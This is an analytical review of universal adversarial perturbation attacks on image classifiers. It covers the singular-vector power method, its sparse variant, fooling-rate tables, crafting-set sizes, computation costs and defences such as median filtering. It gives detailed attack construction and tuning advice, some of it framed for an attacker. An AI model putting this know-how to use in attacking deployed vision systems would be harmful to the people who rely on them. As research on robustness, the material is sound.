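The ordinary power method finds the leading singular vector of a matrix $A$ by multiplying a starting vector by $A$ and then by $A^T$, rescaling it, and repeating. Khrulkov and Oseledets use David Boyd's 1974 extension of this method to other norms. Kuvshinova, Tsymboi and Oseledets (2024), in *Sparse and Transferable Universal Singular Vectors Attack*, derive the extension by alternating between two easy maximisations.

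The derivation rests on a standard fact about norms. If $q'$ is the number with $1/q + 1/q' = 1$, then $\|b\|_q$ is the largest value of $y \cdot b$ over all $y$ with $\|y\|_{q'} = 1$. The problem becomes

$$\max_{\|v\|_p = 1}\ \max_{\|y\|_{q'} = 1}\ y^T A\, v.$$

For a fixed $v$, the best $y$ is proportional to $\psi_q(Av)$, where

$$\psi_r(b) = \mathrm{sign}(b)\,|b|^{r-1}$$

acts on each entry separately. For a fixed $y$, the best $v$ is proportional to $\psi_{p'}(A^T y)$ by the same argument, with $1/p + 1/p' = 1$. One full step is therefore

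$$v \leftarrow \psi_{p'}\!\left(A^T \psi_q(Av)\right), \qquad v \leftarrow \frac{v}{\|v\|_p}.$$

For a maximum-norm budget, $p = \infty$ and $p' = 1$, so the exponent in $\psi_{p'}$ is zero and only the sign is left:

$$v \leftarrow \mathrm{sign}\!\left(A^T \psi_q(Av)\right).$$

If every entry of $v$ must lie between −1 and 1, $z \cdot v$ is largest when each entry of $v$ equals the sign of the matching entry of $z$. The perturbation therefore changes every pixel value by the full budget, except where an entry of $z$ is exactly zero.

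*Adversarial Training is a Form of Data-dependent Operator Norm Regularization* (Roth, Kilcher and Hofmann, 2019) derives the same update from gradient ascent. The gradient of $\|Av\|_q$ points along $A^T\psi_q(Av)$. Each iteration takes a step of size $\alpha$ in that direction and projects the result back onto the vectors of norm 1. As $\alpha$ grows, the old $v$ has less effect on the result, and with $p = \infty$ the projection reduces a very large vector to the signs of its entries. The power method is therefore projected gradient ascent on the linearised change in the layer's output, with an infinitely large step.

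Neither half of the step can lower $y^T A v$, so $\|Av\|_q$ never falls. With $p = \infty$ there are only finitely many sign patterns, so the value must eventually stop rising. The original algorithm has no such guarantee, but this guarantee applies only to the linearised change in the layer, not to the fooling rate. The run can also stop at a local maximum. For $p = \infty$, Roth and colleagues list the exact problem as NP-hard when $q$ is 1 or 2, so no known algorithm is sure to solve large cases in a reasonable time.

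### Two images with one unit each

Suppose the chosen layer has a single unit and the batch has two images. Their Jacobians have one row each, $(2, 1)$ and $(0, 1)$, and stacking them gives

$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 1 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Take $p = \infty$ and $q = 2$, so that $\psi_q$ leaves its argument unchanged, and start from $v = (1, -0.5)$.

1. $Av = (2 - 0.5,\ -0.5) = (1.5, -0.5)$, with norm $\sqrt{2.5} \approx 1.58$.
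2. $A^T(1.5, -0.5) = (3,\ 1.5 - 0.5) = (3, 1)$.
3. Taking signs gives the new $v = (1, 1)$.

At $(1, 1)$, $Av = (3, 1)$ and $A^T(3, 1) = (6, 4)$. The signs of $(6, 4)$ are again $(1, 1)$, so the method has reached a fixed point, with singular value $\sqrt{10} \approx 3.16$. The ordinary singular vector of the same matrix, scaled to a maximum norm of 1, is about $(1, 0.62)$. It changes the layer's output by only 2.69 because its second entry is below the limit of 1.

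A small change to the matrix creates a local maximum. If the second row is $(0, 2)$ instead of $(0, 1)$, then $(1, 1)$ is still a fixed point, with value $\sqrt{13} \approx 3.61$, but $(1, -1)$ becomes one too. It gives $Av = (1, -2)$ and $A^T(1, -2) = (2, -3)$, which has the same signs as $(1, -1)$, and its value is only $\sqrt{5} \approx 2.24$. The result depends on the starting vector, so trying a few random starts and keeping the largest singular value is sensible.

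Even at the true maximum, the method cannot distinguish $v$ from $-v$, because $\|A(-v)\|_q = \|Av\|_q$, but the two can affect a classifier differently. In the earlier example with images A, B and C, the vector $(1.1, 1.0)$ fools all three images and $(-1.1, -1.0)$ fools none. In a network with 1,000 classes, the opposite direction will usually meet some other boundary, so the difference should be smaller. Khrulkov and Oseledets mention that the solution is defined only up to sign but don't compare the two versions. Measuring the fooling rate of both on a few hundred images would show which to use.

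### Products without the matrix

For the first pooling layer of VGG-19 and a batch of 64 images, the matrix of stacked Jacobians has about 51 million rows and 150,528 columns. Its 7.7 trillion entries would take roughly 30 TB at four bytes each. Most of them are zero, because a unit this early in the network depends on a patch of the image only a few pixels across, so a compressed format would be much smaller. Compression stops helping in deeper layers, where each unit depends on most of the image.

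The power method never needs the individual entries, only the products $Av$ and $A^T u$. Automatic differentiation, the machinery that computes gradients during training, supplies both. For one image, $A(x)^T u$ is the gradient of the single number $u \cdot h(x)$ with respect to the pixels, which takes one backward pass. The other product takes a second differentiation. The number

$$g(u) = v \cdot \left(A(x)^T u\right) = u \cdot \left(A(x)\,v\right)$$

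is linear in $u$, so its gradient with respect to $u$ is $A(x)v$. With the matrix above and $v = (1, -0.5)$, $g(u) = 1.5\,u_1 - 0.5\,u_2$, and its gradient $(1.5, -0.5)$ is $Av$, as in step 1.

For the stacked matrix, a program computes the products image by image or in parallel. It stacks the vectors $A(x_i)v$ and sums the vectors $A(x_i)^T u_i$. Khrulkov and Oseledets call the procedure the stochastic power method because it uses a random batch instead of the full set of images. They kept the same 64 images throughout a run and found that drawing a new batch at each iteration barely changed the fooling rate.

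### The fast gradient sign method as a special case

Khrulkov and Oseledets remark that their problem includes the fast gradient sign method as a special case. In this case, the batch is one image and the "layer" is the loss itself, which is a single number. The Jacobian is a single row, the loss gradient $g$, and the problem is to maximise $|g \cdot v|$.

The sign vector solves this problem for $p = \infty$, not for $p = 1$ as they say. Take $g = (3, -1)$. With $p = \infty$, each entry of $v$ can be as large as 1 in absolute value, so the best choice is $v = \mathrm{sign}(g) = (1, -1)$, which gives $|g \cdot v| = 4$. With $p = 1$, the absolute values of the entries can add up to at most 1, so the best choice is $v = (1, 0)$, which puts all the weight on the largest entry of $g$ and gives 3. The general formula in the paper by Roth and colleagues also reduces to $\mathrm{sign}(g)$ for $p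 = \infty$. The mix-up probably comes from the conjugate exponent $p'$, which is 1 when $p = \infty$.

The correspondence also holds only up to sign. The fast gradient sign method adds $\mathrm{sign}(g)$ because that raises the loss. But $-\mathrm{sign}(g)$ solves the singular-vector problem equally well, even though adding it would lower the loss and make the network more confident in the correct label.

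### Fooling rates by layer

Khrulkov and Oseledets computed perturbations with $p = \infty$, $q = 10$ and the same 64 images for three networks. They scaled each perturbation to the usual maximum norm of 10 and tested it on the ImageNet validation images. In 2018, four students at their institute in Moscow, including Gadetsky and Voronkova, repeated the experiment with PyTorch's pretrained networks. The table lists the layers that both groups used, ordered by depth within each network.

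| Network and layer | Singular value | Fooling rate | Singular value, 2018 repeat | Fooling rate, 2018 repeat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16, block2_pool | 1,166 | 52% | 1,567 | 56% |
| VGG-16, block3_conv1 | 2,200 | 39% | 2,447 | 43% |
| VGG-16, block3_conv2 | 3,147 | 50% | 5,057 | 47% |
| VGG-16, block3_conv3 | 6,283 | 50% | 8,586 | 44% |
| VGG-19, block2_pool | 785 | 60% | 1,631 | 56% |
| VGG-19, block3_conv1 | 1,275 | 33% | 2,415 | 44% |
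| VGG-19, block3_conv2 | 1,601 | 50% | 5,044 | 47% |
| VGG-19, block3_conv3 | 3,064 | 52% | 10,517 | 46% |
| ResNet-50, conv1 | 60 | 44% | 61 | 47% |

Every rate is several times what random noise of the same size achieves. The three later ResNet-50 layers in the original experiment gave 34% or 35%, and those in the repeat gave 29% to 35%. The two groups agree closely on which layer is best in each network, but less closely on the rates, which differ by up to 11 percentage points for VGG-19's block3_conv1.

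Within a network, a larger singular value doesn't mean a higher fooling rate. In both experiments and both VGG networks, block2_pool has the smallest singular value of the four layers and the highest fooling rate. In the repeat on ResNet-50, the singular value rose from 61 at conv1 to 669 at the deepest layer tested, while the fooling rate fell from 47% to 29%.

Khrulkov and Oseledets see a better match between singular values and fooling rates when comparing networks. They plotted the singular values of all layers and found them generally largest in VGG-19, smaller in VGG-16 and much smaller in ResNet-50, which is also the order of the best fooling rates. But at each of the four layers in the table, VGG-16 has a larger singular value than VGG-19, even though VGG-19 has the higher best fooling rate.

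The singular value should be only weakly linked to the fooling rate, because it depends on a scale that has no effect on the network's predictions. The VGG networks use ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and leave positive inputs unchanged. Multiplying one layer's weights and offsets by 10 and dividing the next layer's weights by 10 would therefore leave the network's function unchanged. The singular value for the first of these layers would become ten times larger, but the singular vector and its fooling rate would stay the same.

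A better way to test whether the Jacobian matters is to change it through training and measure the effect on the attack. Khrulkov and Oseledets suggested adding the Jacobian norms of some early layers to the training loss as a defence, but did not test it. Co, Rego and Lupu, in *Jacobian regularization for mitigating universal adversarial perturbations*, later derived upper bounds on the effect of universal perturbations from Jacobian norms. They report that penalising these norms made networks up to four times more robust with no loss of clean performance. The size of the Jacobian therefore seems to affect vulnerability, even though comparing singular values across layers is a poor way to find the best attack.

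### The effect of q

The exponent $q$ determines how much weight each unit receives, because $\psi_q$ raises the change in each unit to the power $q - 1$ in the update. With $q = 1$, only the sign of the change counts, so all units that change have equal weight. With $q = 2$, a unit that changes twice as much as another has twice the weight. With $q = 5$ it has 16 times the weight, and with $q = 10$ it has 512 times. The matrix stacks all the images, so the same weighting applies between images, and a large $q$ lets a few strongly disturbed images dominate the direction of $v$.

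In the limit $q = \infty$, the exact solution is the sign of the row of $A$ with the largest sum of absolute values. That row corresponds to one unit and one image, so the solution would disturb that unit as much as possible for that image and affect other images only incidentally. This makes it a poor choice for a universal perturbation.

Khrulkov and Oseledets chose $q = 10$ as a smooth substitute for $q = \infty$, because Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues had reported their highest fooling rates for the maximum norm. Those results concern $p$, the norm that limits $v$, so they don't help in choosing $q$. When Khrulkov and Oseledets varied $q$ on the block2_pool layer of VGG-19, larger values gave clearer edge-like patterns and higher fooling rates up to about $q = 5$. As they added images, the fooling rate levelled off at roughly 63% for $q = 5$, compared with 60% for $q = 10$.

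The best value of $q$ depends on the network. Kuvshinova and colleagues searched over layers and six values of $q$ from 1 to 10 on nine newer networks. The best $q$ was 5 on four of them, 3 on two, 2 on two and 1 on the last. Neither 7 nor 10 was best for any network, so the method can probably do slightly better than the original experiments showed.

### How good is the linear approximation?

The linear approximation assumes a small $v$, but a perturbation that changes every value by 10 is 30 to 40 times as long as the average DeepFool perturbation for CaffeNet or GoogLeNet. In a ReLU network, the approximation is exact if no unit before the chosen layer switches on or off, but a perturbation this large will switch many of them.

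Roth and colleagues tested the linear approximation on CIFAR-10 with a seven-layer network. They compared the actual change in the last hidden layer with the change the Jacobian predicts, for random and adversarial perturbations of growing length. Networks trained to resist attacks stayed close to linear over the whole range of perturbations used in training. The ordinary network departed from linearity at much smaller perturbations, and the largest singular value of its Jacobian grew as the perturbed input moved away from the original image. Khrulkov and Oseledets attacked ordinary ImageNet networks, so the approximation is probably poor for those networks' deeper layers, though Roth and colleagues used small images and single-image attacks.

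In the linear problem, the best direction is the same for every budget, so one solution can be rescaled to fit any of them. Because a real network is nonlinear, the direction that works best at a budget of 2 units per pixel value may not be the best at 10.

One can remove the linearisation and maximise the actual change, $\|h(x+v) - h(x)\|_q^q$, by gradient ascent. Its gradient with respect to $v$ is

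$$q\,A(x+v)^T\,\psi_q\!\left(h(x+v) - h(x)\right),$$

which has the same form as the power step. The only differences are that the Jacobian now belongs to the perturbed image and that the true change in the layer replaces $A(x)v$. Like the cosine losses, this objective has a zero gradient at $v = 0$, so the run needs a random start.

Kuvshinova and colleagues compared the two approaches using 256 crafting images. The power method had the higher fooling rate on eight of the nine networks, averaging 32% against 25%. This does not show that the linear version is better, because they searched for the power method's layer and $q$ but ran the unlinearised attack on the layers that suited a third method. Still, the results give no sign that the linear approximation limits the attack.

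In ResNet-50, conv1 is the first convolution and comes before any ReLU, so its output is exactly a linear function of the pixels plus a constant. Its Jacobian is therefore the same for every image, and the perturbation doesn't depend on which images are used to craft it. The equation $h(x+v) - h(x) = Av$ holds exactly except where pixel values hit the edge of the valid range. Even so, the perturbation fools the network on only 44% to 47% of images, and approximation error can't explain why it fails on the rest.

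### Does disturbing a layer change the label?

Khrulkov and Oseledets say it seems reasonable that a large change in an early layer would alter the prediction, but this doesn't follow from the mathematics. Suppose the two rows of the matrix from the worked example belong to two units of one layer for a single image. The perturbation that disturbs the layer most, $(1, 1)$, changes the units by $(3, 1)$. If the rest of the network computes the logit gap between two classes as the first unit minus three times the second, the gap changes by $3 - 3 = 0$. The perturbation $(1, -1)$ changes the units by only $(1, -1)$, but it changes the gap by $1 + 3 = 4$.

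The measured fooling rates show that real networks are between these extremes. Much of the disturbance reaches the output, since even the worst layer's perturbation fools the network on about three images in ten. Layers near the input tend to work best, and Kuvshinova and colleagues found the same on their nine networks. Roth and colleagues found that ordinary gradient attacks on single CIFAR-10 images align strongly with the leading singular vectors of the last hidden layer's Jacobian, and more weakly with lower-ranked ones. An attack on the output therefore tends to disturb that layer strongly too. Roth and colleagues' result doesn't extend to the early layers that Khrulkov and Oseledets found most effective.

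Many of the perturbations look like the images that researchers have generated to activate individual units in an edge-detecting layer of GoogLeNet. Khrulkov and Oseledets take this as a sign that the perturbation disrupts edge detection, and note that it adds many new edges to the picture. *On the Structural Sensitivity of Deep Convolutional Networks* (Tsuzuku, 2019) gives a related reason for regular patterns. The ordinary singular vectors of a linear convolutional layer are Fourier basis functions, which are waves of a single frequency, and in tests, networks of several architectures were sensitive to waves of particular frequencies.

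Attacking early layers also seems to leave the network less certain than Cos-UAP and FG-UAP do. With the perturbation from Khrulkov and Oseledets, the top prediction for a picture of mashed potato changed from "mashed potato" at 68% to "flatworm" at 27%, and VGG-19 classified other example images as "letter opener" and "candle". As they gradually increased the size of the perturbation for one image, the two highest class probabilities became roughly equal. Although they suggest that low probabilities may mean the attack moves images away from the decision boundary, equal top probabilities mean that the image is close to the boundary between those two classes. A small change may be enough to restore such an image's old label, but a handful of examples can't show how common this is.

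### Sparse singular vectors

With a maximum-norm budget, the power method changes every pixel value slightly. Kuvshinova and colleagues adapted the method to change a few pixels a lot by requiring that at most $k$ entries of $v$ be nonzero.

Only one half of the alternating step changes. For a fixed $y$, write $z = A^T y$. The aim is still to maximise $z \cdot v$, and with $p = \infty$ each nonzero entry of $v$ can contribute at most $|z_j|$. The best $v$ therefore equals the sign of $z_j$ at the $k$ positions where $|z_j|$ is largest, and zero elsewhere. In the worked example with $k = 1$, the power step from $(1, 1)$ gives $z = (6, 4)$, so only the first entry is kept and $v = (1, 0)$. Then $Av = (2, 0)$ and $A^T(2, 0) = (4, 2)$, so the first entry is kept again. The singular value falls from 3.16 to 2, but half of the "image" is left unchanged.

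This truncated power method easily gets stuck when $k$ is small from the start, so Kuvshinova and colleagues begin with a larger $k$ and reduce it during the run. Their printed schedule recalculates the reduction factor from the current $k$ each time, so each reduction is smaller than the last. If $k$ starts at ten times the target, ten reductions would leave it at more than twice the target. Calculating the factor once, from the starting $k$, reaches the target exactly. The method can also keep or drop whole patches of 4 by 4 or 8 by 8 pixels instead of single entries.

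They computed each perturbation from 256 validation images, chose the settings on 5,000 others and measured the fooling rate on the rest. The sparse perturbations changed at most 5% of the pixels, each by up to the full pixel range. At full strength, adding $v$ and clipping to valid values turns any pixel value into 0 or 255. The dense perturbations had the usual budget of 10 on the 0–255 scale. DeiT-B and ViT-B are vision transformers, and the other seven models are convolutional networks.

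| Network | Best $q$, dense | Dense singular vector | Sparse singular vector | Patch width, sparse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-101 | 5 | 50.1% | 94.6% | 4 |
| ResNet-152 | 5 | 35.9% | 94.8% | 4 |
| Wide ResNet-101 | 1 | 36.4% | 94.4% | 4 |
| DenseNet-161 | 3 | 34.3% | 89.1% | 1 |
| Inception-v3 | 2 | 27.9% | 85.0% | 1 |
| ViT-B | 5 | 26.0% | 52.5% | 1 |
| DeiT-B | 3 | 31.1% | 43.4% | 1 |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 5 | 34.4% | 37.1% | 1 |
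| EfficientNet-B3 | 2 | 13.5% | 15.2% | 1 |

On average, the sparse perturbations fooled 67% of images and the dense ones 32%. Kuvshinova and colleagues reported a sparse average of more than 50% when they summarised the work for a journal in 2025.

The attacks in the two columns have different budgets, so the results don't show that sparsity makes an attack more efficient. Changing 2,509 values, the usual $k$ for single pixels, by 255 each gives a perturbation with an $L_2$ norm of about 12,800 before clipping, more than three times that of the dense one. The perturbation is also visible as a scatter of bright and dark dots. Kuvshinova and colleagues argue that this is acceptable because the dots don't stop anyone from recognising the picture, a weaker requirement than the near-invisibility that Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues wanted. The sparse attack can equal the dense one with fewer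 pixels, 0.27% of the image for ResNet-152 and 0.56% for Inception-v3.

For the sparse attack, $q = 1$ was best on every network, while the results for the dense attack were mixed. With $q = 1$, the changed pixels spread more evenly over the image, which may explain the advantage. The results are sensitive to the patch width. Going from single pixels to 4-by-4 patches cut the rate on ViT-B from 52.5% to 15.4%. On Inception-v3, with the other settings fixed, the rate was 85.0% with single pixels, 22.4% with 4-by-4 patches and 77.7% with 8-by-8 patches. The dip at 4-by-4 has no obvious cause, but some runs may have ended at poor local maxima.

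On ViT-B, the changed pixels form a nearly regular grid. The network divides each image into square patches, and the grid follows their borders. The best layer to attack was the first encoder layer, directly after this division, so here the perturbation exploits the architecture's use of patches.

Because the perturbation consists of small, extreme spots, an obvious defence is a median filter, which replaces each pixel with the middle value of its neighbourhood. A 3-by-3 filter lowered the fooling rate from 37% to 17% on EfficientNet-B0 and from 15% to 9% on EfficientNet-B3, but raised it from 89% to 95% on DenseNet-161. A 3-by-3 median removes isolated dots, so the changed pixels for DenseNet-161 may lie close enough together for the filter to leave them in place. The rate on this network stayed at about 80% or above for every filter width up to 15 pixels. On the EfficientNets, wider filters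 raised the rate again because the blurring itself changed the predictions.

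## How many images and how much computation does each method need?

Khrulkov and Oseledets computed their perturbations from 64 images, while the original algorithm usually uses 10,000. An attacker may not have that many suitable photographs. The number of images also largely determines the running time, because every method runs the network on each image many times.

### Fooling rate against crafting-set size

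Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues varied the number of images they used to compute a perturbation for GoogLeNet. With 500 images, fewer than one per class, the perturbation fooled the network on more than 30% of the validation images, compared with 78.9% when they used the full 10,000.

Khrulkov and Oseledets made the same kind of measurement for singular vectors, using the block2_pool layer of VGG-19. With $q = 10$, 16 images gave a fooling rate of 56%, compared with 60% from 64 images. Even with $q = 5$, the rate levelled off near 63%. They also ran the public code for the original algorithm with 128 images, which gave a fooling rate of only about 20%. Using the 2016 curve for GoogLeNet, they estimated that the original algorithm would need about 3,000 images to reach 60%, so this number is only a rough guide for VGG-19.

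The singular-vector method therefore does much better with few images, but it stops improving early. With 10,000 images, the original algorithm fooled VGG-19 on 77.8% of validation images, well above the singular-vector method's 63%.

The most useful figures for the gradient methods come from Zhang, Xu and colleagues, who ran several methods with 500 and with 10,000 training images. The table gives fooling rates on the network used to craft the perturbations. AT-UAP, by Li and colleagues, strengthens each image before every update.

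| Network | Original, 500 | Original, 10,000 | SPGD, 500 | SPGD, 10,000 | AT-UAP, 500 | AT-UAP, 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 48.7% | 84.3% | 89.2% | 96.3% | 93.8% | 96.7% |
| GoogLeNet | 15.9% | 55.0% | 55.4% | 86.1% | 80.6% | 92.6% |
| VGG-16 | 26.7% | 75.4% | 73.1% | 92.8% | 90.1% | 96.7% |
| VGG-19 | 26.1% | 74.8% | 65.5% | 92.9% | 88.0% | 95.5% |
| ResNet-152 | 18.0% | 57.4% | 18.9% | 90.3% | 80.5% | 92.1% |
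| Average | 27.1% | 69.4% | 60.4% | 91.7% | 86.6% | 94.7% |

With 500 images, the original algorithm does little better than random noise on GoogLeNet and ResNet-152. These runs probably understate its performance. The 15.9% fooling rate on GoogLeNet is about half of what Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues reported for the same number of images, and the rate with 10,000 images is also much lower than theirs.

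SPGD loses 7 points on AlexNet and 71 on ResNet-152. Some of this loss may come from taking fewer steps rather than using fewer images. Zhang, Xu and colleagues list 20 passes in batches of 125. If they used these settings for every run, 10,000 images gave 1,600 steps and 500 images gave 80.

In their test on Inception-v3, Shafahi and colleagues made more passes over smaller sets, with 100 passes for 500 images, 40 for 1,000 or 2,000, and ten for anything larger. The attack still improved markedly once the images outnumbered the 1,000 classes, so too few steps can't fully explain why smaller sets produce weaker attacks.

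AT-UAP holds up much better, and the dynamic maximin method that Zhang, Xu and colleagues propose averages 92.3% with the same 500 images.

### Does the crafting set need an image of every class?

Kuvshinova and colleagues ran the gradient attack with only 256 images on their nine newer networks. It fooled the networks on 8% to 19% of the test images, averaging 15%, while the dense singular vectors averaged 32%. They attribute the weak result to the gradient attack needing more images than there are classes.

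That may be a good rule for plain gradient steps, but it isn't a general requirement. A set of 500 images covers at most 500 classes, which account for half of the validation images. AT-UAP fooled VGG-16 on 90.1% of all validation images, so even if it fooled every image from the classes in its crafting set, it must have fooled at least 80% of the rest. By the same calculation, the singular vector for VGG-19, computed from 64 images and with a fooling rate of 60%, fooled at least 57% of the images from classes it was not computed on.

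The number of images at which gradient steps overtake singular vectors depends on the network. On VGG-19, SPGD with 500 images reaches 65.5%, slightly above the singular-vector method's plateau. On ResNet-152, SPGD with 500 images reaches only 18.9%, while Kuvshinova and colleagues got 35.9% from a singular vector computed with 256 images. The comparison is approximate because these figures come from different experiments, and Kuvshinova and colleagues tuned the layer and $q$ for each network.

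### A small dataset and no dataset

Radji tested the original algorithm on VOC2012, which has 20 classes and, by his count, about 5,000 validation images. He took a VGG-11 network trained on ImageNet and retrained only its last layer, which gave 75% accuracy. He then computed the perturbation from 1,000 of the validation images, 50 per class, with an $L_2$ budget of 2,000. The algorithm stopped at a fooling rate of 56%, short of its 80% target, which Radji attributes to the small number of images.

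His graph of the whole validation set shows a fooling rate of only about 40% at that norm. If the 56% refers to the crafting images, as the algorithm's stopping test implies, the rate on the remaining 4,000 or so must be about 36%, which is 20 points lower. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues found almost no gap between crafting and new images with 10,000 crafting images, so Radji's crafting set does seem to have been too small, even with five times as many images per class as the ImageNet protocol. The perturbation was still far better than random noise, which needed a norm of about 10,000 to fool 40%. Radji tried only one set size and changed the network and the dataset together, so his result can't isolate the effect of the image count.

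At the other extreme, some attackers use no photographs. The perturbations that Li and colleagues computed from optimised grey images averaged 88%, compared with 60% for SPGD with 500 photographs. *Data-free Universal Adversarial Perturbation with Pseudo-semantic Prior* (2025) tests another data-free method on nine convolutional networks and compares it with earlier data-free attacks and with a gradient method that needs images.

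### Why a few images can be enough

Five hundred images can be enough to compute a perturbation for ImageNet, even though it has 150,528 entries, because the perpendiculars to the decision boundary near different images lie mostly in a much smaller space. This is why Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues fooled nearly 38% of new images with a random vector from just 100 leading directions of that space, against 10% with a random vector from the full input space. With an $L_2$ budget, the original algorithm's $v$ is always a combination of DeepFool steps, since projection only rescales it. A few hundred steps can cover much of the shared space, and further images mainly help to choose a better direction within it.

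Kamath, Deshpande and colleagues (2020) turned this idea into a method and a theorem in *Universalization of Any Adversarial Attack using Very Few Test Examples*. They compute an ordinary attack for each image, scale it to length 1, and stack the results as the rows of a matrix. The universal perturbation is the matrix's leading singular vector, the direction that best matches all the rows.

The theorem concerns how many images are needed to find that direction. Let $u$ be the unit attack direction for a random image, and let $\lambda$ be the largest eigenvalue of the average of $uu^T$. Then $\lambda$ is the average squared length of the part of $u$ that lies along the best common direction. It would be 1 if all the images had the same attack direction. The number of images needed is at most of the order of

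$$m \sim \frac{r \log d}{\epsilon^2}, \qquad r = \frac{1}{\lambda},$$

where $\epsilon$ sets the accuracy. The accuracy also depends on the gap between $\lambda$ and the next eigenvalue, because two almost equally good directions are hard to tell apart.

If attack directions were spread evenly over 100 dimensions instead of all 150,528, $r$ would fall from 150,528 to 100, and the bound would shrink by a factor of about 1,500. This comparison only illustrates the scaling, since an even spread leaves no gap between the eigenvalues. The bound also depends on the logarithm of the number of pixels, which is only about 12 here. Kamath and colleagues acknowledge that their bound requires more images than they needed in practice.

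In their ImageNet tests, 64 images worked as well as 128 or 1,024, but the fooling rates were low. With a perturbation of 4% of the average image norm, the usual limit, their method fooled VGG-16, VGG-19 and ResNet-50 on 9% to 13% of images. The original algorithm, limited to the same 64 images, fooled them on 9% to 11%. Both results are close to the rates for random noise. With a perturbation of 14%, the rates were 24% to 38% for their method and 28% to 36% for the original.

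So the leading direction stabilizes quickly, but it is not necessarily a strong attack. The theoretical guarantee does not ensure a strong attack either. The lower bound that Kamath and colleagues prove on the universal fooling rate is the per-image attack's rate minus at least $1 - \lambda$, so it is useful only if $\lambda$ is close to 1. They acknowledge that the method of Khrulkov and Oseledets, which reaches a fooling rate above 40% using 64 images, is stronger.

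One likely reason is that the singular-vector method gets much more information from each image. DeepFool and a loss gradient each give one direction per image, while the Jacobian of VGG-19's block2_pool layer has a row for each of the layer's 401,408 units. Convolutional layers also apply the same filters across the whole image, so a single photograph tests them on thousands of different patches.

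For ResNet-50's first convolution, a single blank image would work as well as 64 photographs because the layer's Jacobian is the same for every image. The fooling rate probably levels off early for a similar reason. Once the batch represents the layer's Jacobian well, more images add little, and the remaining failures come from the choice of objective.

### What one step costs

A forward pass runs the network on an image, and a backward pass computes the gradient of one number with respect to the pixels. The two take roughly similar amounts of work. The methods use them as follows:

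| Method | Passes for one image | Images at once |
|---|---|---|
| Original algorithm | 1 forward to check the label; if $v$ fails, about 10 backward and 1 forward per DeepFool step | one |
| Gradient step | 1 forward and 1 backward | a whole batch |
| Power method, per iteration | about 3 backward-type passes, only through the layers up to the chosen one | a whole batch |

The amount of computation the original algorithm needs depends on how many images $v$ already fools. Suppose that during one pass over 10,000 crafting images, $v$ already fools 6,000, and each of the other 4,000 needs two DeepFool steps. The label checks take 10,000 forward passes through the network, the DeepFool steps take $4{,}000 \times 22 = 88{,}000$ passes, and measuring the fooling rate at the end takes another 10,000, for a total of 108,000. Taking gradient steps over the same images once takes 20,000 passes, about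 a fifth as many.

The original algorithm also has to process images one at a time, which uses a GPU much less efficiently than processing them in batches, so the difference in running time can be larger than the difference in the number of passes.

Each iteration of the power method takes three passes per image, two to compute $Av$ and one to compute $A^T u$. The method never adds $v$ to the images, so a program can store the results of the initial forward pass and reuse them. With 64 images and 30 iterations, the three passes add up to $64 \times 30 \times 3 = 5{,}760$, each through only the first four of VGG-19's 16 convolutional layers. A standard SPGD run, with 20 epochs over 10,000 images, takes 400,000 passes through the full network.

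### Measured running times

Khrulkov and Oseledets timed the power method at about 0.06 seconds per image and iteration on one Tesla K80 graphics card. At that rate, 32 images and 30 iterations take about 58 seconds, hence their claim that a perturbation with a fooling rate of about 60% takes one minute. They extrapolated this estimate from the time for a single image and left out the time needed to set up the derivatives, which is done only once. On the same hardware, the original algorithm took about ten minutes with 128 images and reached the 20% fooling rate mentioned above.

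The claim that gradient steps are 13 times faster than the original algorithm comes from Shafahi and colleagues, who timed both methods on two networks in their ImageNet comparison with 5,000 images and ten passes:

| Network | Original algorithm | Gradient steps | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inception-v1 | 9,856 s | 482 s | 20.4 |
| VGG-16 | 6,076 s | 953 s | 6.4 |

The figure of 13 is the average of the two ratios. The ratio of the total times, 15,932 and 1,435 seconds, is 11. The paper doesn't name the graphics processor, and the ratio would change with the hardware and the batch size. The ratio for VGG-16 is close to the fivefold difference in passes counted above. Inception-v1 is a much lighter network with many small layers, so processing images one at a time probably slows it more.

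The newer gradient methods give back some of this advantage. Zhang, Xu and colleagues timed four of them on VGG-16:

| Method | Time | Memory |
|---|---|---|
| SPGD | 28 min | 19,620 MiB |
| AT-UAP | 73 min | 20,210 MiB |
| Gradient aggregation | 89 min | 10,382 MiB |
| Dynamic maximin | 141 min | 20,714 MiB |

Gradient aggregation, the method of Liu and colleagues, combines the gradients of many small batches into one update, so it needs about half the memory of SPGD but takes three times as long. Zhang, Xu and colleagues argue that the extra time is negligible because an attacker computes a universal perturbation only once. The extra time matters more to researchers who, like Shafahi and colleagues, compute new perturbations throughout a network's training.

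### The cost of tuning

The count of 64 images includes only those used in the power method. The attacker also needs images to choose a layer and a value of $q$. Khrulkov and Oseledets compared layers on the 50,000 validation images, and on VGG-19 choosing the wrong one of four neighbouring layers could have reduced the effect by almost half.

Kuvshinova and colleagues set aside 5,000 images for this choice, about 20 times as many as they used for crafting. Their search for the sparse version of the attack took 765 GPU-hours on A100s for nine networks, an average of 85 per network. Tuning a dense singular vector should take less time because it doesn't require a search over patch sizes, of which they tried three. It would still take far longer than the one minute that Khrulkov and Oseledets report for a single run. An attacker could shorten the search by starting with an early layer and a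 $q$ between 1 and 5, since these usually worked best.

Avdovic and Ulbrich (2025) reached a similar conclusion about tuning in *Universal Adversarial Perturbations: A Review*. They compared the original algorithm with the singular-vector method on four fairly recent, compact networks that neither original paper had used, crafting and testing on separate sets of ImageNet images. The singular-vector method was more effective when the crafting set was very small. With more images and a target above 80%, the original algorithm was more reliable and easier to use. It produced effective perturbations on all four networks, while the singular-vector method's success varied greatly between networks and often depended on extensive tuning.

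The public summary of the project gives no fooling rates, image counts or running times and doesn't name the networks, so the size of these differences is unknown. Their direction agrees with the other evidence. The best dense singular vector that Kuvshinova and colleagues found on their nine networks fooled 50% of images, well below the 80% at which the Darmstadt researchers preferred the original algorithm. The Darmstadt project did not include gradient steps, which don't require choosing a layer. In the runs by Zhang, Xu and colleagues, gradient steps beat the original algorithm with both 500 and 10,000 images.

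## Why do gradient-built perturbations weaken on new images, and what helps?

With only 500 crafting images, SPGD loses far more of its fooling rate than AT-UAP, which strengthens each image before every update. SPGD's drop therefore comes partly from how it uses the images, not just from having so few.

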